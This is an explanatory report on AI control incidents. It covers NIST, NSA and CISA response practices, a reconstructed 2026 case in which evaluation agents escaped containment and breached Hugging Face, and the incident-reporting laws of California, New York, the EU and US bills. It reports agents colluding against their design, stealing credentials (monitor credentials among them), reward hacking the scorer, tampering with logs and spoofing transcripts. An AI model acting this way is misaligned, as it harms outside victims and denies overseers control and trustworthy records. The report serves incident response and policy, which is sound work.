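These restrictions may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested, because the network is closed and the websites are copies. If a team can't avoid this by controlling connections more finely, it should keep the restrictions anyway, because people on the open internet have not volunteered to be part of the test.

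## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an incident

Even a well-prepared test can go wrong, and the developer then has to find out what its agents are doing, stop them and decide when they may run again. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The practices build on general guidance for cyberattacks, in which responders usually try to evict an outsider. In a control incident, responders are dealing with the developer's own agents, which start inside the network, often hold valid passwords and may be running in hundreds of copies.

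The table condenses the practices from accounts by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents the least access they need, and expect them to find any gap |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Agree severity scores, hold drills, use outside auditors and assess the risk before starting |
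| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary, then watch the model, its supporting software, the machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests, and keep agents away from them and their logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep the weights, checkpoints, test environment and logs, including actions that the controls blocked |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Halt the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they reached |
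| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from trusted versions and test every barrier before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

A developer that applies these rules follows eight steps: it detects the problem, assesses its severity, stops the agents, preserves evidence, tells those affected, rebuilds, verifies the repairs and resumes.

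### From the first signal to a stop

Security staff usually look for intruders, but an agent in a test has authorised access, so they can only recognise a violation if somebody has written down what the agent may do. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May 2026 found that ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss unauthorised agent actions. The practices therefore include monitoring the agent's reasoning as well. They also include canaries, decoys placed where no agent should go, so that any contact raises an alarm. If the monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's output, the developer should assume that the output could contain an attack on the monitor.

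The severity of an incident involving an AI agent is harder to judge than that of a data theft, where responders can count the stolen records. Even if the agent has done no damage yet, it may have shown that it will break out of containment when a task is difficult. Responders have to consider what it could reach next and whether other copies would do the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a firm that cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

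A developer can reduce both kinds of error by settling some cases in advance. For example, an action that changes another party's data could stop the run automatically, while a strange internal message could go to a named person within the hour. It would also help to make stopping easier than continuing, by letting the engineer on call stop any run alone but requiring a senior colleague's agreement to let a suspicious one continue.

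Shutting down an AI agent has to cover more than one machine, because the agent may hold permissions across many connected services and the same weights may be running in unrelated jobs. By contrast, a company can often contain an ordinary malware infection by disconnecting a laptop. The agencies also want rules for shutting down an agent when monitoring fails, since it could be doing anything unseen. All of these measures require a current list of where every version of the model is running.

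### Keeping the model as evidence

Investigators normally copy disks and logs after a break-in, but after a control incident they also need the model. Its output can vary under similar conditions, so they may be unable to reproduce the event even with the exact weights, and they have little chance with different ones. Training keeps changing the weights, so a developer that saves only the newest version may overwrite the one that caused the incident.

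Checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during training, can show when the behaviour began. Suppose a developer has 64 of them. It tests one in the middle, sees whether the behaviour is already there, and repeats this in the remaining half, so it needs six rounds because 2⁶ = 64. If the behaviour appears in 8% of runs, each round takes 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 95%.

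The whole search takes about 216 runs, which is practical if the checkpoints still exist. The search assumes the model kept the behaviour once it learned it, which may not be true.

The saved model is also dangerous because it is the one that broke out, so the developer should restrict access to it and record who opens it. The logs may contain personal data or stolen passwords, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the evidence practices with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident occurs. Under the practices, humans verify the key facts in the agent's own account of the incident, and the developer cross-checks them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the agent's faults.

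### Rebuilding without teaching the wrong lesson

A company hit by ransomware restores a backup from before the attack. If an agent misbehaved because of something it learned in training, a backup of the model from the day before the incident probably has the same problem. The developer has to find a version from before the model learned the behavior, or remove the behavior through further training.

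Using reinforcement learning to train out the behaviour can make matters worse. Suppose 100 agents break out of a test to find the answer, and a monitor catches 80. If the developer penalises those 80 and still rewards the other 20 for correct answers, the model learns to break out in ways the monitor misses. The agencies call the alternative "training-safe recovery", which means repairing the model without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. Leaving all the affected runs out of training seems safer than penalising only those the monitor caught, though it doesn't remove what the model has already learned. The developer should also fix the task that prompted the break-out.

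Before restarting, the developer tests its barriers again and can replay the agents' actions to see whether the new controls would catch them. It then records its decision and the remaining risk.

### The Hugging Face breach

The largest known control incident of 2026 happened before these practices existed. In July, agents in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, broke into Hugging Face. The timeline below follows OpenAI's August technical report, except for the date Hugging Face cut off access, which comes from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's forensic report. The last column compares the response with the later practices, whose numbers are in brackets.

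| Date in 2026 | What happened | Practice present or missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for each other on an internal software service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices part of this. | Detection present (3), escalation missing (2) |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test. | Detection present (3), shutdown missing (6) |
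| 4–6 July | The overloaded service fails. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, take it offline, preserve its storage, revoke credentials and warn its maker of the flaw. | Evidence and repair present (5, 6, 7), escalation missing (2) |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations. | Verification inadequate (7) |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and find Hugging Face users' credentials. | Containment and timely detection missing (1, 3) |
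| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. | Detection missing at OpenAI (3) |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who caused it. OpenAI contacts it as a customer. | Notice missing (8), since OpenAI doesn't know its agents were involved |
| 19–20 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads it to its agents. On 20 July it tells Hugging Face and stops ExploitGym. | Detection, shutdown and notice present (3, 6, 8) |
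| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. | Disclosure present (10) |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved and locks up the weights. It finds one more version running and stops it on 29 July. | Evidence present (5), pause of similar agents late and at first incomplete (6) |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs. | Outside review and disclosure present (2, 10) |

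Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. OpenAI traced its agents a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, because other activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure had set off an alarm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also told law enforcement five days before OpenAI came forward. Whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach is a separate question.

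OpenAI took 23 days after the June alarm to stop the evaluation. As in Irregular's tests, staff could infer little from suspicious activity alone, because the agents' assigned task was hacking. The message board should have been a clearer sign of trouble, because the designers had meant each agent to work alone. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant it was, so the failure was more one of escalation than of detection.

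Before the restart on 7 July, responders had removed a shared credential, closed the known weaknesses and limited what agents could request. These repairs would have been sensible after an ordinary intrusion, but by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. A replay of the June incident might well have missed this route, because it would have tested only the one that responders had just closed. After 20 July OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and at first denied the agents' workloads all outside access. A developer that doesn't yet understand why its agents broke out should probably do the same before its first restart.

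The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, Dubach notes, from 9 to 13 July. Even spread over five full days, this is about

17,613 ÷ (5 × 1,440) ≈ 2.4 actions a minute.

At that average rate, agents would have taken less than three and a half hours to use up the illustrative containment tolerance of 500 outside actions suggested earlier. The true rate must have been much higher at times.

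The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The fourth practice, on protecting monitors, addresses this danger. On 19 July another internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Responders who stop an agent therefore also need to look for anything it left behind that other agents could use.

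### What the investigations found

OpenAI blamed a rare combination of factors: the agents faced tasks they could not solve, the models had been trained to keep trying, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. It describes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Some training had encouraged this. Axios reports that agents increasingly probed their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after doing so.

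The agents that created the new message board on 8 July had been in training while the first one existed. The timing doesn't prove it, but they may have learned to create message boards during that training, which would fit the agencies' concern about recovery during training. OpenAI could repair the software in two days, but the repair didn't remove whatever the model had learned.

OpenAI also ran the review system from its commercial products on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Although this was the company's own check, made after the incident, it weakens the case for running tests of hacking ability without live review. Filters that block hacking would spoil the measurement, but a monitor that watches for actions outside the test would not, as long as it leaves permitted actions alone.

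*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. It is a joint report by METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt adds that agents found a universal way to cheat at ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat and also tried to tamper with logs.

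The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, and Fortune (2026) likewise reports that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. According to noze, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scoring program worked. These explanations could both be true, of different agents or at different times. Dubach records that an edit to one of the published accounts softened a claim about an answer key. The difference affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would help against agents trying to copy them, but agents trying to deceive the scorer would still have a reason to break out.

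Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, or falsified. At that rate, a random sample of 20 has about a 77% chance of including at least one false transcript (1 − 0.93²⁰). The victim's logs are therefore an important check, and they helped here. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had seen one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation.

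Greenblatt says OpenAI set the period for the outside investigators to examine as 7 to 13 July, but the version of the report on Redwood's site gives the start of the period as 26 June. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reprints the report's opening, confirms that the work focused mostly on the July week. Neither the training incidents in May nor the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was a main subject. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did much more thoroughly than why training produced such agents. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes.

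### Decisions to stop and restart

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it. Each workload could restart only after meeting requirements for isolation, network access, monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. Executives received regular reports throughout the response. The company made these decisions itself and did not need a regulator's approval to restart.

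The later pauses went beyond the models involved in the breach. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a pause of training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that reached an outside chatbot from a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

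Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July to search its records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it also described pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself what to stop. OpenAI's August run restarted, but it is unclear whether either company had resumed all of its other paused work by December.

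These pauses show that developers will stop valuable work after an incident, but they are less reassuring about how developers decide to restart it. An outsider can check whether a network blocks forbidden connections, but not whether a company is confident. OpenAI's July conditions were better because they named the kinds of safeguard that each workload needed. A useful restart record would also list the tests the system passed, the remaining risks and the executive who accepted them. Someone outside the team waiting to use the model should write the record, since that team loses time every day the pause continues.

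### What outsiders get from the practices

The complaint in TechRadar that the practices neglect outsiders is weakest on notification. Practice 8 covers outsiders whose systems the agents exploited on the way to another target, as well as the final victims. It would have covered the customer of the cloud company Modal whose application OpenAI's agents used to launch part of the attack. Developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. This help is unusual, because attackers rarely hand over a record of an attack.

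Voluntary guidance can't guarantee that notice of an incident arrives in time. According to a TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal. Logs are usually kept for 90 days, which would leave six days to save the earliest ones. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia. A rule requiring prompt notice would not have helped during that time, because Anthropic did not know there was anything to report.

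The author also objects that Practice 6.4 tells a developer to revoke only the credentials under its own control. This limit is hard to avoid, since OpenAI could not legitimately log in to Hugging Face and change its passwords. It could, however, identify the stolen ones. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Whatever the developer does, the victim must change its passwords, rebuild its machines and search for anything the agents left behind.

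The list of things to monitor also omits the login and permission records of the systems in which the agent acts, though it covers the model, its supporting software, the machine and the network. An outside company may hold the only copy of those records, and the agent cannot easily rewrite them. In the July case, 7% of transcripts were false, so developers have as much reason as the victims to want those records included.

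Victims may also need AI tools. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead reconstructed the events with GLM 5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in its logs from being sent elsewhere. It then rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models. A developer would do better to offer that access when it first notifies the victim.

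### NIST's plan to revise its general guidance

The practices cover training and evaluation, and most organisations follow broader advice. NIST published the current version of its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update the guide for AI. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also intends to set up a standing group of practitioners and to examine what AI developers should log, which could lead to changes to its separate log-management guide.

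The division comes from the May workshop, where *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI from harm caused by AI. The paper listed prompt injection under attacks and reward hacking under malfunctions. The Hugging Face breach would not fit neatly into either part, because OpenAI was dealing with a malfunction and Hugging Face with an intrusion, and each needed the other's evidence to understand what had happened. The two parts will therefore need a common procedure for incidents that begin at one organisation and cause harm at another.

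Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an incident caused by AI also requires that harm has occurred. On 27 June OpenAI's agents had not yet entered Hugging Face, so a responder using that definition could have decided there was no such incident to handle. Part B, if NIST writes it, should include near misses, as the October practices do, so responders have a reason to act on the first alarm.

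## What the law requires developers to report

While engineers stop the agents and save the evidence, the developer's lawyers have to work out whether the law requires a report and, if so, to whom and by when. In December 2026, reporting duties for frontier developers were in force in California and the EU, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had demanded reports of AI incidents, but Congress had not passed a law requiring them.

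Compliance officers should work from the statutes, because even careful summaries get details wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a US law firm, wrote that California's reporting duty applies to large frontier developers, but the statute, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, covers every frontier developer. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, the 15-day deadline runs from the incident, but under the statute it runs from discovery. If an incident happens on 1 April and the developer discovers it on 1 June, the report is due by 16 June. Under the Assembly analysis, it would have been due by 16 April, before the developer knew about the incident.

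| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
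| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after learning of the incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

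### California and New York

A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Suppose a model that a developer uses for its own programming switches off the log of its commands and sends a false log to the monitor. The developer could give the date, explain why this deception pointed to a materially higher risk of catastrophe, describe the event in two sentences and note that the model was in internal use. It would not have to explain why the model did it, or say who was affected or what has changed since. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it isn't required to.

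A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must notify an appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority may not be the Office of Emergency Services, so a cautious developer would also send the office the ordinary report.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state's Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and governor an annual summary that doesn't identify any developer. These rules don't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy of a report. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what failed and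 what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the plain statement very short.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed wide duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she had agreed with the legislature brought the act into line with California's. A New York report has the same four parts, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Private citizens can't sue to enforce the act.

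The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Since most frontier developers operate in both states, New York's deadline will probably govern in practice. A developer that has already told New York gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. New York's reports will also go to a department that supervises banks and insurers and already receives incident notices from them. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the new office will enforce some of the act's provisions and the state's Attorney General will enforce others.

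### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days for this. The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a document developers can sign to show how they comply. Kodama and Chen list its deadlines:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
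- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death, its first report is due by 11 March and updates are due by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any pattern the developer has noticed since release, and the measures it has taken or recommends. The developer must also keep its records for at least five years and tell customers and users how to report incidents. The Act's confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets the developer submits.

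OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this part of the Code. Meta did not, so it must show by other means that it meets Article 55. A late report breaks the Code, but the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act. To do so, it would have to show that the delay was undue. The Code's deadlines would be an obvious standard for judging this, even for a company that never signed. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The possible fines are much larger than the American ones: 3% of turnover is €900 million for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion.

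Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These systems are finished products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and medical care. People easily confuse this duty with the one in Article 55 because both have deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

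For example, a software company might build a tool on a developer's model to rank job applicants, and the tool might systematically reject people of one ethnic group. The software company would report the violation of the applicants' rights to the national authority under Article 73. The developer would report to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model was involved. Article 73 would not apply to an agent that escapes from a training run, because the agent is not a product for a sensitive use.

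### The White House demand

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the group called notifying the government and repairing the harm a national security duty, not a voluntary step (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). It added that delayed notification would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

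This demand has no evident basis in statute. Trump created the group with a social media post, and MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's role would carry. A president can direct federal agencies, but an agency generally needs power from Congress before it can fine a private company for failing to file a report. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it doesn't supply that power either. UA.News found no penalty in the demand and no way to check compliance.

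Officials could still put pressure on a developer that did not report. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force plans a coordination committee that includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Those agencies can investigate fraud, consumer deception and computer crime. But they would be acting against the underlying conduct, and the failure to report might not itself break any federal law.

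The task force put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. But two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

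On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. After that meeting, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had still not announced a mandatory requirement. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which gives it until 1 February 2027 counting from the announcement, or 12 February counting from the first formal meeting. In the meantime, developers can use the voluntary channels that NIST, the NSA and CISA set up in October.

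Even if Congress does nothing, Michael's voluntary federal standards could become binding through state law on developers that choose them over a state's own rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent to them and aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and failing to do so violates California law. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, as Davis Polk notes. A federal standard would have to be precise enough for a state to compare with its statute, and a general demand for immediate disclosure is too vague for that.

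### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident had occurred. A developer that discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

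The first report would resemble California's, and the Under Secretary could add items by regulation. Only officials with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who chose to receive the reports could see them. The maximum fine would be $1 million, as in California, but small developers would not be exempt and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A developer could therefore be fined up to $30 million for filing a report 30 days late.

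The bill has not become law and its text is changing. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version under which more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, the federal 72-hour limit would presumably replace California's 15-day limit. A state law with a 24-hour limit but a narrower definition of an incident would be harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law was more protective.

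A House bill of 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This duty can apply before a model does any damage, because it depends on what the model can do.

A Senate bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to require companies to report anything posing an acute national security risk within 72 hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, this would apply to companies with at least $100 million in AI contracts if they, or the developer of the model they use, recently spent at least $1 billion on AI research. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Edward Markey's bill for an investigation board includes voluntary, anonymised reporting of near misses for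 cybersecurity events in general, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Bills that Congress doesn't pass lapse when its term ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still move faster than Congress. But states can also meet federal resistance: a Utah bill with a 15-day reporting duty died after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

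### Which events count

The definitions of a reportable event matter more than the deadlines, because a developer has no deadline for an event that doesn't qualify. The table shows how four sets of rules apply to the same events. New York's definitions are close enough to California's that the results should usually be the same.

| Event | California | EU Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | US practices (voluntary) |
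|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | No | Only if it causes another listed harm | Yes | Yes, if the agent took significant uninstructed actions |
| A model deceives its developer to get round monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not by itself | Yes, on the same condition as in California | Yes, if significant and uninstructed |
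| A model's bad medical advice leads to one death | No | Yes | No | No |
| A monitor stops an agent just before it breaks out | Only if the agent also deceived its developer as above | No | Only if this was a loss of control or such a deception | Yes, as a near miss |

California's law defines four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) that has come to pass. The fourth, deception by a model, is reportable even if no one has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for theft and loss of control, which is its biggest improvement on the state laws.

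If a developer learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone had copied the weights of its best model, the FRONTIER Act, if it were law, would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The EU's Code would require one by Saturday. California would require one only if the thief or a buyer used the model to hurt someone, and by then the report would not help find the weights.

The clause on deception is the most original part of the American definitions, but three conditions narrow it. The model must have subverted its developer's controls or monitoring, the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk, and it must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The last condition is reasonable, since researchers who set out to make a model deceive them shouldn't have to file a report each time it does. But a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception,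 so a model that falsified its logs during one could still cause a reportable incident. The developer judges whether its own model's behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and it can easily persuade itself that it doesn't.

A developer also can't report deception it hasn't noticed, so the better a model is at deceiving its monitors, the less likely it is to trigger this duty. Developers will therefore mostly report deceptions that failed or only partly worked. These are still worth reporting because the next model may succeed.

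The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control," so under the bill one developer might report an agent that sent a single email without permission, while another might report only an agent that it couldn't shut down. Congress could fill this gap by using the October definition of a control incident and expanding it to cover agents that act on planted instructions.

The laws don't clearly cover training and internal use. The American laws were written with internal use in mind, since the reporting form has a line for it. But California's law and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an agent escapes when the developer has used 6 × 10²⁵ operations on its model, a lawyer could argue that the model isn't a frontier model yet and that the reporting duty doesn't apply, even though the company would already count as a frontier developer.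 The FRONTIER Act also requires a model to be available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, so whether it covers a model that has never left the laboratory is open to dispute.

The EU has a similar gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could cite this exclusion after an incident in training, although the AI Office could answer that a model's risks, and so the provider's duties, begin well before release. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence applying the reporting duty to any model in training that the developer expects to cross the threshold.

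Near misses fall outside all the binding rules unless the event also meets another part of the definition. The case for including them is strong, because the first forbidden connection can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. But a model under test may attempt thousands of forbidden actions a day, and reporting each one within 72 hours would overwhelm the authority. A more practical rule would require developers to report promptly when only luck or one working safeguard prevented harm, and to cover other near misses in a regular summary.

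### Why the first notice comes before the full report

Other industries have used reporting clocks for much longer. Most of them require a quick notice and a fuller account later.

| Field and rule | First notice | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| EU banking: DORA | 4 hours after the firm classifies an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | An update within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest update |
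| US banking: federal regulators' computer-security rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | None under this rule |
| General cybersecurity: the EU's NIS2 Directive | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | A fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notice |
| US securities: Form 8-K | 4 business days after a company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | An amendment when missing information becomes available |
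| US nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules | 1 hour after the operator declares an emergency, or 4 or 8 hours for many lesser events | A written report within 60 days of discovery |

The two reports serve different purposes. A nuclear operator phones the regulator within the hour so officials can prepare to respond. The operator can't know the root cause by then, and the regulator doesn't need it yet. The written report comes weeks later, after engineers have examined the equipment, and other plants can use it to look for the same fault. If the rules required only one report, the operator would have to choose between sending a guess immediately and sending a good explanation once it was no longer urgent.

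Securities law is different because the report is for investors. A company must publish it, and the reporting deadline runs only from when the company determines that the incident matters to shareholders. A control incident may be dangerous yet cost a large frontier developer almost nothing, so the developer might not have to tell shareholders about an event that its safety regulator urgently needs to know about.

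By these standards, California's reports can come too late to serve as a warning, since developers have fifteen days to file them, and the four short items they must contain are too little for an investigation. The EU's Code has the right sequence, and its final report is the most useful of those that AI laws require. But its shortest deadline is two days, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. New York and the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines than California but, like California, don't require developers to explain the cause of an incident.

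The deadline also depends on which event starts the clock. Suppose an alarm sounds on Monday, engineers think by Wednesday that an agent has probably broken out, and they confirm it the following Monday. A 72-hour deadline falls on Saturday if the clock starts at reasonable belief, but five days later, on Thursday, if it starts at confirmation. Under DORA, a bank must report within four hours of classifying the incident and within 24 hours of first becoming aware of it, so delaying the classification can't extend the deadline beyond 24 hours.

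None of these deadlines starts to run until somebody notices the incident, so they would have done little about the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A developer with poor monitoring thus gets more time than one with good monitoring. Incident reports should therefore include both the date the incident began and the date the developer found it, so the authority can see the delay and ask about it. California's form includes only the date of the incident, though the office can compare that with the date it receives the report.

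A sensible rule would require frontier developers to send a notice within 24 hours of reasonably believing that an agent has acted outside its limits or that someone has taken a model's weights. The notice would state which model was involved, whether it had stopped, who might be affected and whom to call. The developer would send an update at 72 hours and a full account of the causes within 60 days, with monthly progress reports if the investigation took longer.

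Engineers may object that reporting takes people away from the response when they are needed most. That is a good reason to limit the first notice to one page and to accept the same page in every jurisdiction. Some notices would be false alarms, and a developer should be able to withdraw them without penalty. If it fears a fine for being wrong, it will wait until it is certain.

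## Applying the reporting rules to incidents of 2026

In August 2026, after finding that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government server, OpenAI waited for certainty before reporting it. It told the government almost a month later. OpenAI missed no deadline, because Australia had no reporting law for AI incidents, but it has since conceded that it should have given notice with the facts it had. This case and two of Anthropic's show how a compliance officer would classify an event and work out when a report is due.

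### Classifying an event and counting the days

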